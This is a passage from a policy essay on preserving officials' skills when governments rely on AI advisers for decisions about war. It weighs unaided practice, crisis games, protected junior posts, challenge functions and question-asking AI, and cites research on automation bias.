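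| Half | about 42 minutes | about 109 |
| All | 50 minutes | 100 |

Working without AI one time in ten would thus add about 5% to the time and reduce quality by less than 2%. The loss would be greater if AI improved or if officers grew slower without it, though slower officers would also need the practice more.

Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects proposals from an Australian National University project that ended in 2025, and one of them defends this kind of inefficiency. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen wants governments to keep some "slack" in decisions about war, so that people can still improvise when something happens that the software can't handle. He compares a fully optimised system to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison explains why spare capacity can be worth keeping, but it doesn't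 show that unaided practice creates the right kind.

The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether alternating between working with and without AI preserves a skill, since detection without AI fell in Poland but not in Japan.

### Crisis games for senior officials

Ministers and their most senior advisers would have to take over in the worst crises, and they have the least time to practise. They could practise in crisis games where an AI adviser stops working halfway through or gives a persuasive but mistaken briefing. For the reason the French investigators gave, the players shouldn't know in advance whether or how the adviser will fail. The adviser should be right in most games, because officials could otherwise learn to distrust it too much. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if managers artificially made it fail more often.

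Renic suggests using virtual reality to find the point at which people can no longer exercise meaningful control. Organisers of a simulation could run similar crises at different speeds. If officials question the AI adviser when they have three hours but approve whatever it recommends when they have twenty minutes, the government has some evidence that it shouldn't rely on their approval in the faster crises.

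These games take half a day from busy people, and some will send a deputy. It would be hard to show that the games worked, because real crises are rare and each differs from the game. The best evidence for teaching general strategies comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in tournaments over four years, less than an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. Practice also helped. This is an impressive gain from so little training, but the forecasters did not have to make decisions overnight for a frightened government.

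### Protected junior posts

In a brief for Erskine's report, the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that subject experts should make the central decisions whenever governments use AI for advice on war. She wants governments to keep training and assessing these experts, and she doesn't think technicians who mainly understand the software can adequately replace them. But the people who will be experts in 2040 are junior officers now, and they need posts where they can develop that expertise.

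A ministry could protect some junior posts from cuts, even if software could produce the same papers. Ten posts at an assumed £60,000 each would cost £600,000 a year, and a finance ministry would see little extra output for the money. The posts would achieve little if the people in them spent their days pasting text from an AI adviser. The FAA tells airlines to treat manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills. Similarly, a ministry could have newcomers write some briefs alone in their first year. Their head of department would correct these drafts before the newcomers saw what the AI would have written.

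No one has tested whether protected posts produce better senior officials. The case for them rests on the trials in which learners who let AI supply the answers learned less, and on Britain's shortage of trade negotiators. The small comparison of doctors trained with and without AI suggests that keeping newcomers away from it altogether could also be a mistake.

### A standing duty to challenge

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes in Erskine's report that Australia embed a "challenge function" in its net assessment work, which compares the strengths of rival states. Staff in this role would routinely question intelligence analysis produced with AI, starting before a crisis so that it becomes a habit. Britain's Ministry of Defence provides a model. After an official inquiry criticised the decision to invade Iraq, the ministry published a handbook in 2018 that encouraged anyone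 to raise a reasonable challenge, and in 2022 it set up an office for net assessment and challenge.

A duty to object gives a junior officer permission to contradict a paper that everyone else likes, but it works less well when the objector is only playing a role. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone told to act as devil's advocate. A ministry might do better to find an officer who already doubts the AI's assessment than to assign the job by rota.

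Challengers can also be wrong. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B criticized the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power as too complacent, but much of the group's own assessment later proved exaggerated. Staff who challenge an AI adviser therefore need to record how often they overturn correct advice as well as how many errors they catch.

The duty takes time, and managers under pressure will be tempted to cut that time. An officer with four minutes to challenge a forty-page assessment will probably just sign it. Erskine and Davis warn that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures by shortening the time allowed for checks, until people come to see the checks as redundant.

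Heng also wants better education in how AI works, which should help an officer see that a confident paragraph may rest on thin data. But an officer can understand how a language model works and still be unable to tell whether an adversary is bluffing or preparing to invade. In the West Point experiment, knowing about AI didn't predict who would resist wrong advice.

### AI that questions the officer

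An AI adviser could also help preserve skill by withholding its answer. The officer would draft the assessment, and the system would prompt her to explain why she discounted the embassy's report, or what she would expect to see if the mobilisation really were an exercise. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on reports analysts have drafted themselves, suggesting evidence they have overlooked and pointing out weaknesses in their reasoning.

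In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the AI turned its explanation into a question. Their 204 participants judged whether short arguments were logically valid, and were better at spotting flawed ones when the AI asked a question than when it told them what was wrong. In the Turkish school trial, hints prevented most of the harm to later results but brought no gain over practice without AI. Questions and hints may therefore prevent a loss of skill without adding any.

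A system that asks questions is slower to use than one that gives answers, and an officer with a deadline can turn to an ordinary chatbot instead. The system's questions also direct her attention. If six good questions cover the border and none cover the disarmament treaty, she may feel that she has examined the matter thoroughly. To guard against this, she would need to list her own doubts before reading the system's questions.

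### Rivals who don't stop to practise

All these remedies take time, and a rival government may not spend any time on them. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's report, describes a hypothetical case in which procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions so much that they weaken deterrence. An adversary might attack because it expected the response to come too late. Osoba also argues that deskilling comes with useful specialisation. An officer who spends time collating cables by hand has less time to learn to supervise several AI systems.

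The objection is strong against slow procedures during a crisis, but weaker against practice beforehand. A staff that writes a tenth of its routine briefs unaided in a quiet month can still use AI for everything once troops start moving. The objection applies more to the half-page written before seeing the AI's view, because that would be most useful in a crisis. A ministry could cut it to three lines when time is short, or have one officer write it while another reads the AI's paper.

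Small improvements in how staff handle crises could outweigh the errors they make while practising. In the invented example of 200 matters, if staff handled a tenth of the routine ones unaided, their extra errors would do about 1.6 units of harm. If the AI erred in 40% of crises, staff would prevent 0.8 units of harm for each additional percentage point of those errors they corrected, so practice would need to raise the share corrected by two points to offset the harm. If the AI erred in only 5% of crises, practice would need to raise that share by about 16 points. The calculation leaves out officers' time, but it shows why better AI makes practice harder to justify, even though, as Bainbridge saw, it also gives people less practice on the job.

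### How much practice is enough

The research doesn't support any particular amount of manual practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period in each shift but didn't say how long, and the FAA advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month "unless based on scientific evidence". American airline pilots are legally required to make at least three take-offs and landings in 90 days, but the rule doesn't require them to fly the rest of the trip by hand.

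There is a little evidence on how long people can go without practice. Pilots who stopped flying were worse at recalling procedures after four months. In Lubold and colleagues' study, those who had been away for one to two years gathered and combined information slightly less often than the others. An officer with an AI adviser never stops work completely, so these intervals don't apply directly to her. They still suggest that an annual exercise might be too infrequent for procedures she never otherwise uses. The trouble with holding patterns suggests that total hours may matter less than whether the practice includes the task she would have to take over.

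A ministry could run an experiment to find out how much practice without AI its officers need. It could randomly assign teams to write either one brief in twenty or one in five without AI, and test everyone unaided every three months. If the teams with less practice did as well after two years, the others could cut back. The ministry would need enough teams to tell a real difference from chance, and would have to start while it still had officers who could write the briefs without AI.
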